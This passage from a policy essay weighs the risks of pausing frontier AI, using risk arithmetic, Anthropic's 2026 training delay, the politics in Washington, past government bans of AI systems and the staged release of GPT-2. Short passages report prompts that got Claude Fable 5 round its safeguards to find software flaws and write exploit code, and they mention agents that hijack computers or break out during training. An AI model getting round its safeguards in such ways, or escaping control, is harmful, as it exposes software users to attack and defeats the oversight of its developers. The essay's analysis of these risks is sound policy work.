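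(1 − *q*) × 3% + *q* × 12% = 3% + 9% × *q*.

Without the pause, the total risk is 5%, so the pause raises it once *q* exceeds two-ninths, or about 22%. For a developer that is a few weeks ahead and plans to stop for a year, *q* is probably higher than that, and for one that is several months ahead and plans to stop for six weeks, it is probably lower.

The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

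| Change to the example | The pause raises total risk if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The rival's risk is 6% instead of 12% | 67% |
| The pause cuts the developer's own risk only to 4% | 12.5% |
| The rival also improves its safeguards, and its risk falls to 8% | 40% |
| The rival would have taken the lead 20% of the time without a pause | 38% |
| The pause achieves nothing | 0% |

The fifth row matters because people often compare a pause with a world in which the careful developer is certain to stay ahead. If that developer might lose its lead even without a pause, only the added risk of losing it counts against pausing.

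The example also assumes that only the leader's model can cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that both companies will build their models whoever is ahead, and that each model could independently cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 16.4% without the pause and 14.6% with it. The pause helps because the rival was going to take its 12% risk anyway. Anyone who relies on displacement has to explain why being first matters so much. The leader might use its model to defend everyone else, or the first system to become much more capable than people might determine what happens afterwards. A company can't assume that either is true just because it wants to be first.

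### A jump after the pause

If a rule stops large training runs but not the construction of data centres, computing power accumulates. Suppose the amount available for one run grows fourfold a year. Without a halt, developers would scale up fourfold twice in two years and could study the first model before training the second. After a two-year halt, they could scale up 16-fold in one step and encounter several new abilities at once. If research into more efficient training also continued, the jump would be larger.

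Progress can build up while a large training run is delayed. Anthropic provided a small example when it put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage, from November 2026 to January 2027. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted smaller-scale research had continued and would make up some but not all of the lost time. Chip supply would also respond slowly to a halt. Praveen Agrawal of the bank OakNorth told NDTV, in *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026), that data centres already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028.

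Fewer chips might accumulate during a long slowdown, because companies buy them partly to train stronger models. When investors worried that the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections would slow the industry's expansion, Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% in a day and AMD's fell 17.3%. One day of share prices is weak evidence about chip orders, but it suggests that investors expect policy to affect those orders.

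Governments could also prevent the jump directly by limiting how much larger each run may be than the last when training resumes. Or they could stop chips from accumulating. A bill that Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June 2026 would pause construction of new data centres until legislation protects the public from AI's dangers. But if only the United States did this, it would gradually lose the advantage in computing power that, on Parrack's account, allows it to slow down. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes broad bans on data centres as badly reasoned measures that a political backlash could produce, and recommends preparing better ones in advance.

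### Late defences, exemptions and delayed cures

The case of the model that finds software flaws showed that holding a model back can leave defenders without a tool. A slowdown could do this on a larger scale if attackers could still get strong models from developers who had not slowed down. If every developer slowed down, attackers would also get stronger models later, which would give defenders more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's September 2026 essay, warns that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

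Defenders often need time more than they need a stronger model, because someone has to install each fix. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman said that companies might have to pace development so that society could "harden around" new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The objection that slowing down increases risk is strongest when a company has finished a model and keeps it from everyone, because someone could still steal the model while defenders get no benefit from it. Delaying the training run avoids both problems.

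Holding models back also gives their developers sole use of them. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, according to ChinaTalk, and longer waits before release would extend that advantage. Legal exemptions could concentrate power elsewhere. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also predicts that regulating frontier companies will let the largest ones, which can afford the lawyers, write the rules and keep others out.

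The worry that rules would concentrate power is a good reason to limit what officials may do and to publish their decisions. It is a weaker reason to have no rules, since power is already concentrating without them. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judges that two American companies dominate progress at the frontier. Rules that apply only to frontier companies also leave smaller ones alone. The worry is more serious for an international halt that permits only one project, because nobody else could compete with it.

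A slowdown may also prolong dangers that AI could reduce. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, roughly a third of the world's total. A one-year delay would then result in 20 million additional deaths. It would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction, which would kill eight billion people, by more than 0.25 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce that chance by about 2.5 points. Counting future generations would justify a delay for a smaller reduction in risk, but neither calculation supports a delay if the extra time wouldn't make AI safer.

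Critics of one company slowing down alone sometimes argue both that this would delay benefits such as cures and that less careful rivals would take the company's place, but these objections partly cancel out. If rivals quickly replace the company, patients get the cures at about the same time. If nobody can replace it, the cures are late, but no careless developer has taken the lead.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

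In February 2026, Anthropic used the displacement argument to argue that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Amodei had applied the same argument to countries in 2023, when he told Congress that pausing American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries.

The argument that slowing frontier AI would increase risk holds if a rival is likely enough to take the place of a developer that slows down, and if that rival is dangerous enough. Both conditions are hard to check, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing they are met. Later events in 2026 supported some parts of the argument and weakened others.

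In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They described every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone together. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that this was a request to prepare, not to slow down yet.

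Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing regardless of what the others do, although all would be better off if they stopped together. This explains why a company will not slow down alone, but it doesn't show that doing so would endanger the rest of the world, as Anthropic claimed. A company might lose a lot of revenue by pausing alone, even if the pause made everyone else slightly safer.

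In his September essay, Amodei gives a reason to slow down that he thinks was missing in 2023. Back then, he writes, nobody could have said how to use the extra time, because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. He argues that researchers can now study such behaviour in real models, and that "an extra year or two" of this work could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a pause in the worked example would cut the developer's own risk by much more now than in 2023, so more displacement could occur before the pause increased overall risk.

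He still did not propose that Anthropic slow down alone. The company committed to only one of his plan's three steps, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The other steps were to agree on common limits on the pace with other companies in democratic countries, and then to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He wanted government support for the forms of cooperation between companies that are legally difficult.

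On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic also barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping with research on more capable models for 14 days.

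Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's claimed delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original timetable or will see when training begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, listing it among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. A lone pause is still less useful when outsiders can't verify it, because competitors then have little reason to respond.

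Another case suggests how a longer delay can affect a developer. In October, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. That supports the displacement argument, at least with respect to the company's lead. But Anthropic released new versions of its best models in November, so the delay had not stopped it from competing.

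Competitors sometimes follow a company that acts alone. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. In September, Altman agreed to match Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators. A few hours after the November announcement, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. These responses barely slowed OpenAI. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI released two new models that month, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those models were probably well advanced before anyone heard of Anthropic's delay, so their release shows only that its competitors did not hold back finished models.

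Mowshowitz doubts that setting an example is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic leads its competitors towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that its practices are still badly inadequate. He thinks the company would do better to compete on safety without racing towards superintelligence, because it could set the same example from second place.

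The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Anthropic made in February. A long halt by one developer alone could well give a competitor the lead. A delay of a few weeks for security and alignment work is unlikely to do so, and Anthropic's decision to postpone its own training run suggests that the company now agrees.

### The race argument in Washington

President Trump rejected the September proposal within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving, while Congress was divided and inactive, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

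In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticises the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if a faster country gains a lasting lead, regulation slows a country substantially, and the extra speed makes the country more secure on balance.

Abiri rejects all three. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that abandons its safety rules gets only a brief advantage. On the second, he argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and cites environmental standards, which he credits with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. On the third, he argues that deregulation would spread the means of making biological weapons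 and push countries to deploy systems they cannot control, so each government's race to get ahead leaves every country more exposed. He sees a similar pattern in Beijing, which dropped a proposed licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, though it kept strict controls on content.

Abiri's case is more persuasive as a defence of safety rules than of a slowdown. If leads disappear within months, a country that paused alone would soon lose its lead. The car industry is also a poor guide, because emission standards changed what manufacturers built without requiring them to build more slowly. His third and most relevant point is that a country that wins a race to build something it can't control has not made itself safer, and has encouraged its competitor to hurry too.

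Trump opposes a slowdown on the grounds that other countries would overtake the United States. But without government support, American companies can't easily agree on a common pace, so each has to worry about being overtaken by another. mtslive's *America First* suggests that the United States needs to coordinate with China only if China could otherwise overtake it. If China can't, the United States could set a pace for its own companies without an agreement. ChinaTalk's and Parrack's estimates support this for a moderate slowdown.

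### From the midterms to December

The Democrats' win in November made legislation more likely, but Trump can still veto bills. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by NDTV, 73% of Americans thought technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence.

Amodei's November essay proposed a national law that would require companies to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, admit independent evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before going further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The government could block models that failed independent tests, and new models might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop more advanced ones. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable",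 partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first.

A legal waiting period would remove much of the displacement between American companies, since they would all have to wait, but it would not bind Chinese companies. The loss to American research would probably be smaller than 60 to 90 days for each model, because companies could keep working with their older models. Any such limit needs a way to measure progress. OpenAI has proposed one based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It has published its own figures and asked other companies to do the same.

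The administration has stayed with voluntary measures. On 3 December its AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed a White House accord on AI in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed to do. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aims for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may train its next model. Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend its delay.

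## What past bans and suspensions of AI systems show

Several governments have ordered AI systems off the market or barred particular uses of them, sometimes before anyone had established how much harm the systems did. No government has yet limited how fast a frontier developer may train its next model.

| Case | Authority and legal ground | Evidence when it acted | How long | What the developer changed | How it ended |
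|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, under EU data protection law | One confirmed leak; suspected breaches of privacy law | 30 March to 28 April 2023 | Privacy notice, opt-out from training, age check | Access returned on conditions; a court later annulled a fine |
| DeepSeek in Italy | The Garante, under the same law | The company's refusal to accept that the law applied | From 30 January 2025, with no end date | Nothing at the time | No negotiated return like ChatGPT's |
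| Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Communications authorities, under rules on illegal online content | Sexualised images of real people, already public | Up to about three weeks, from 10 January 2026 | Limits on editing photographs of real people | Access returned, with monitoring |
| Police facial recognition in US cities | City councils, by local law | Tests showing errors and racial disparities | Open-ended; 19 months in New Orleans | Nothing required, since the bans bind the police | Some places replaced the ban with conditions |
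| Prohibited practices in the EU | EU legislators, in the AI Act | Mixed, from documented abuse to doubtful science | Since 2 February 2025, with additions from 2 December 2026 | Sellers must redesign or withdraw the system | In force |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department, under export controls | A report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards | 12 to 30 June 2026 | A new filter, and promises of early access for government testers | Commerce lifted the controls; no court ruled on them |

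### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order against OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. The order cited the leak and the Garante's suspicions that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about how it used their data and did not check users' ages. The Garante had not proved these suspicions, but the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires whoever processes personal data to be able to show that the processing is lawful. OpenAI therefore had a burden of proof much like the one strong precaution imposes, except that it had to show legality instead of safety.

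OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the Garante, the country's data protection authority, ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. On 11 April the Garante listed its conditions for suspending the order, including clearer information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, age checks and a publicity campaign. OpenAI added a privacy notice, an objection form and a question about age, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

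The investigation went on for another year and a half. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that it trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported in December 2024. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the next day, interpreted the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. But according to PPC Land, the court's full reasoning, published in May, was only that the Garante had lost jurisdiction in February 2024, when Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment. Whether OpenAI broke privacy law remains undecided. OpenAI had no such establishment when the Garante imposed the 2023 block, so the ruling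 casts little doubt on that order.

The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January it asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The Garante based the order on that reply and had not found that DeepSeek misused any data.

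South Korea had more success with DeepSeek. The company suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request. It revised its privacy policy and let users opt out of having their prompts used in training, and downloads resumed on 28 April. The suspension did not apply to existing users, and DeepSeek had accepted that Korean law applied to it.

### Grok and the images already in circulation

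Late in 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared undressed. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines within the week. Malaysia's regulator had already sent the companies formal notices and found their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abusive images.

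X had already restricted image generation to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, based on written commitments that officials said they would monitor. British and EU regulators opened investigations over the same images without blocking the service. X was under pressure from all of them at once, so nobody can say how much of the change the blocks caused.

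### Bans on uses

San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, and other American cities followed. The councils had some evidence that the technology made mistakes. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that commercial programs misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Classifying sex is a different task from matching a suspect to a photograph, but the results suggested that error rates in matching would also be unequal. The first widely reported wrongful arrest in the United States based on a false match came to light in June 2020, more than a year after San Francisco's ban.

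Some bans on police use of facial recognition did not last. New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020, but in July 2022, as violent crime rose, it let police use the technology to investigate violent offences. From July 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval before using it. A year later the state replaced that rule with one that set accuracy standards and permitted specified uses. Police also got around the restrictions. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A year later it reported that New Orleans police had received live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network for about two years, despite the limits in the city's law.

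The EU AI Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, cover eight kinds of practice. These include scoring people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet, and inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use faces or other biometric traits to identify people in public in real time, except in listed cases such as a search for a missing person or an imminent terrorist threat. The rule on manipulative systems covers those that are "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm, so an authority can act before anyone is harmed. From 2 December 2026, the amending law adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, a subject the Grok images had brought to legislators' attention.

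### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government came closest to halting a frontier model in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong filters against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to trusted partners working on cyberdefence. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

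On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to deny its Fable 5 and Mythos models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

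The two sides describe the evidence very differently. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described this as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

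Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If so, the shutdown prevented almost no damage from this technique, because attackers already had other tools for it, and Kaivanto's formula would give little reason to restrict the model. The government's best argument would be that a small gap in the filters might lead someone to a larger one that exposed the model's full hacking ability. No one had found a larger gap, but Anthropic conceded that someone probably would eventually.

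Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the department's "evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reported that he confirmed there had been no interagency review, which he said the law did not require. He attributed the technical assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

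The order's legal basis was just as contested. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, Commerce had often sent such letters to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted people of every foreign nationality. It also questions whether answering a user's question exports anything, since the user never receives the model's parameters or code. Rozenshtein found Commerce's authority plausible, at least over the parameters. No court ruled on the order's legality. A legal-technology company that used the models sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access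 returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The Commerce Department relaxed its controls on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies qualified (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also promised government evaluators a share of its computing power, staff to work with them,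 and earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

The order had effects beyond Anthropic. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners whom officials had approved. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme.

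### Precaution or enforcement

Most of these measures enforced rules that already existed. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over images that people had already made and shared, so they did not need the precautionary principle to justify the blocks. The Garante's orders against OpenAI were precautionary in that they came before it had proved its case, but they were based on a suspected breach of privacy law, and the regulator did not have to show that anyone would suffer serious harm.

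San Francisco's ban was closer to strict precaution, because the council restricted a technology over harm it considered likely before there was a public record of that harm in the city. The EU's list of banned practices is only partly precautionary. Legislators had already seen indiscriminate face-scraping happen, but they banned emotion recognition at work partly because the science behind it was weak and the potential for unfair treatment was high.

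The June 2026 order was the most precautionary of these actions, because it responded to an uncertain but possibly serious danger when no one had reported an attack made with the bypass. Yet it would have met few of the European Commission's conditions for using the principle. Anthropic received no scientific evaluation with the order. The government also did not apply the same measure to other models with similar hacking abilities, though the Commission's consistency rule would have required it to consider doing so. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release. Proportionality is harder to judge. The letter named only foreign nationals, and the shutdown was global because Anthropic could not identify them. Officials should have foreseen that, though, and could have asked for a fix to the filter by a short deadline, although according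 to Sacks they had tried something similar and failed.

### Where the users went

Many users found a way round the Italian block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the code that programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe posted on GitHub. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians turned to tools for evading censorship. A later study by the same economists, covering more than 36,000 programmers, found a more mixed effect on output. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more, while experienced ones slowed down on routine work. Both studies found that the four-week block did little lasting damage to work, and the evasion suggests that it also gave less protection than it appeared to.

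Users could not get around the suspension of Fable 5, because Anthropic itself had turned the model off. Customers could switch to other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to check their contracts and rules on data before switching. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported critics' complaints that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

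The shutdown was probably a small part of the reason Chinese models gained so much ground in 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, American models' share of traffic fell from roughly 70% to about 30% in a year. Fortune (2026) attributed the drop to price. The shift began long before June, and Chinese companies released strong new models during the same weeks. OpenRouter's customers also switch between models more readily than most people do, so its figures don't represent the whole market well.

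### Conditions and permanent bans

Short suspensions with conditions have the better record of changing what developers do. Italy got changes to ChatGPT in four weeks, while its fine took 20 months and brought in no money. South Korea got changes to DeepSeek in ten weeks, and Malaysia and Indonesia got written commitments on Grok in less than a month. In each case the authority asked for something the company could do quickly, and the company wanted the market back. DeepSeek's first answer to the Garante showed no such interest, and in that situation an authority can keep an order in force for years without making the system any safer for people who still reach it.

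The comparison makes temporary measures look better than they are, because authorities tend to use them for faults that a company can repair, such as a missing privacy notice. Someone who objects to constant identification in the street may reasonably want a permanent ban, since a more accurate camera would not resolve the objection. Even so, the American city bans suggest that a permanent rule needs enforcement against evasion and a procedure for exceptions. New Orleans and Virginia might have kept more of their protections if they had started with narrow permitted uses, as the EU did for real-time identification. The EU also requires the Commission to review the list of bans every year.

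The June order had no published conditions at the start, so the terms of return were negotiated privately. Anthropic fixed the reported fault, but it also promised much broader cooperation on models it had not yet released. That cooperation may well be useful, but the government could not have defended requiring it as a response to one bypass, and competitors had no written standard showing what they would have to do. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that the administration had in effect introduced a licensing requirement. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale for judging a bypass by how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use in an attack and how easily others could find it. An agreed threshold on such a scale would have given both sides a shared standard to argue from on 12 June.

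### From products to training runs

All of these cases involved systems that people outside the company could use or examine. A user noticed that ChatGPT was showing strangers' conversation titles, and Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it. A regulator has no comparable source of evidence about a model still in training. It would need inspectors, or a rule requiring companies to report, to know there was anything to suspend.

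The consequences of a mistake also differ. If the Garante had been wrong about ChatGPT, Italians would have lost a month's use of a chatbot that many could reach anyway. Wrongly halting a large training run could delay everything the model would have done, and wrongly letting it continue might, on the worst view, be impossible to correct. Conditions for lifting a halt are also harder to write. The Garante could list what it wanted OpenAI to add to a website, but no agreed test shows that a model under training has stopped being dangerous. The nearest precedents are the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026, and the companies decided when to end them.

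Suspending access can prevent misuse of a closed model, but not of one with open weights, and it does not contain agents that break out during training. The June order, for example, left Anthropic's American employees free to keep using both models and to train their successors. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

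## What withholding GPT-2 did to the credibility of AI warnings

A regulator who cannot examine a model in training must rely heavily on its developer's account of the danger. Critics say developers damaged their own credibility in February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and declined to release the full version because people might misuse it. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

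### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening line, the model could continue for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, acknowledged that a good passage usually took a few tries and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI still feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts, so it released only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and code.

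OpenAI was less certain about withholding GPT-2 than people tend to remember. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem. The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the announcement. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, traces the phrase to media coverage.

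OpenAI settled on a staged release of GPT-2 in May 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) gives the sizes of the models and the reasons for releasing them in stages.

| 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasons for releasing this size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train something as good |
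| August | 774 million | Useful applications, minimal evidence of misuse, and early results from research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text barely more credible than the previous size's |

The final release came on 5 November, according to Synced (2019).

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied how convincing GPT-2's text was. In an early experiment, a person picked out the better articles, as a propagandist might, and 72% of one group of readers judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, and wrote in the same post that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

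The later study used no human editor. For each of the three larger models, OpenAI generated 300 stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest models could be due to chance. Some readers suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written their story.

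Other partners found more cause for concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 further on writing from different extremist ideologies, and the copies produced fairly consistent propaganda for each one. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but thought a detector in real use might need to reach at least 99.9%.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing spam and phishing, but no code or attacks. Most of them had little technical skill, and Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention to the announcement had prompted the discussion. If so, the warning had drawn attention to the misuse it was meant to prevent. They also conceded that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

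### Hype, secrecy or good practice

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a general mood of amazement and concern. Academic specialists in language processing were mostly negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract the media. In tweets that Packt Hub collected, the researcher Anima Anandkumar called the decision the "opposite of open" and accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. The researcher Mark Riedl thought the work was good but that secrecy inflated its reputation while stopping anyone from checking it.

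Some specialists found GPT-2 out of the ordinary. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) included an essay by a former OpenAI intern who was shocked by the model's stories. In 2016, the intern had searched an earlier system's output for a single plausible sentence. Some laboratories also followed OpenAI's cautious approach. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their fake-news generator, Grover, in stages, and Hugging Face kept some of its models private.

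Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in about a week. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he kept it private. He conceded in *Addendum* that his copy would have had much less impact than the original, but thought it might still save somebody time building a better one.

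Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a replica of GPT-2. They had no experience of language modelling. They adapted Grover's code and used computing donated by Google, which they valued at about $50,000. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that their results were close to the original's on most of the standard tests they ran. They argued that withholding GPT-2 could work only if it was hard to copy, and that defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text. They had asked OpenAI's researchers for technical details several times, without success. Their reconstruction of the training data was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*.

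OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model delayed public access to a comparable one by about six months. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so skilled teams had waited even less.

### The fear and the delay

People who cite GPT-2 as a false alarm often treat three claims as one, though the evidence for each is different. The claims are that the fear was wrong, that the delay was useless, and that the episode made later warnings less believable.

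OpenAI feared that people would find GPT-2's text convincing and that somebody would exploit this. The Cornell studies supported the first fear. The monitoring found no exploitation, though watching forums is a poor way to detect state propaganda. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that the feared harms had not appeared by the time OpenAI released the full model in November. Withholding that model cannot fully explain their absence, since anyone had been able to download the 774-million-parameter model and the Brown students' copy since August. A few months is a short test, but the fear was probably exaggerated for a model of this ability, even if it may have been right about stronger ones.

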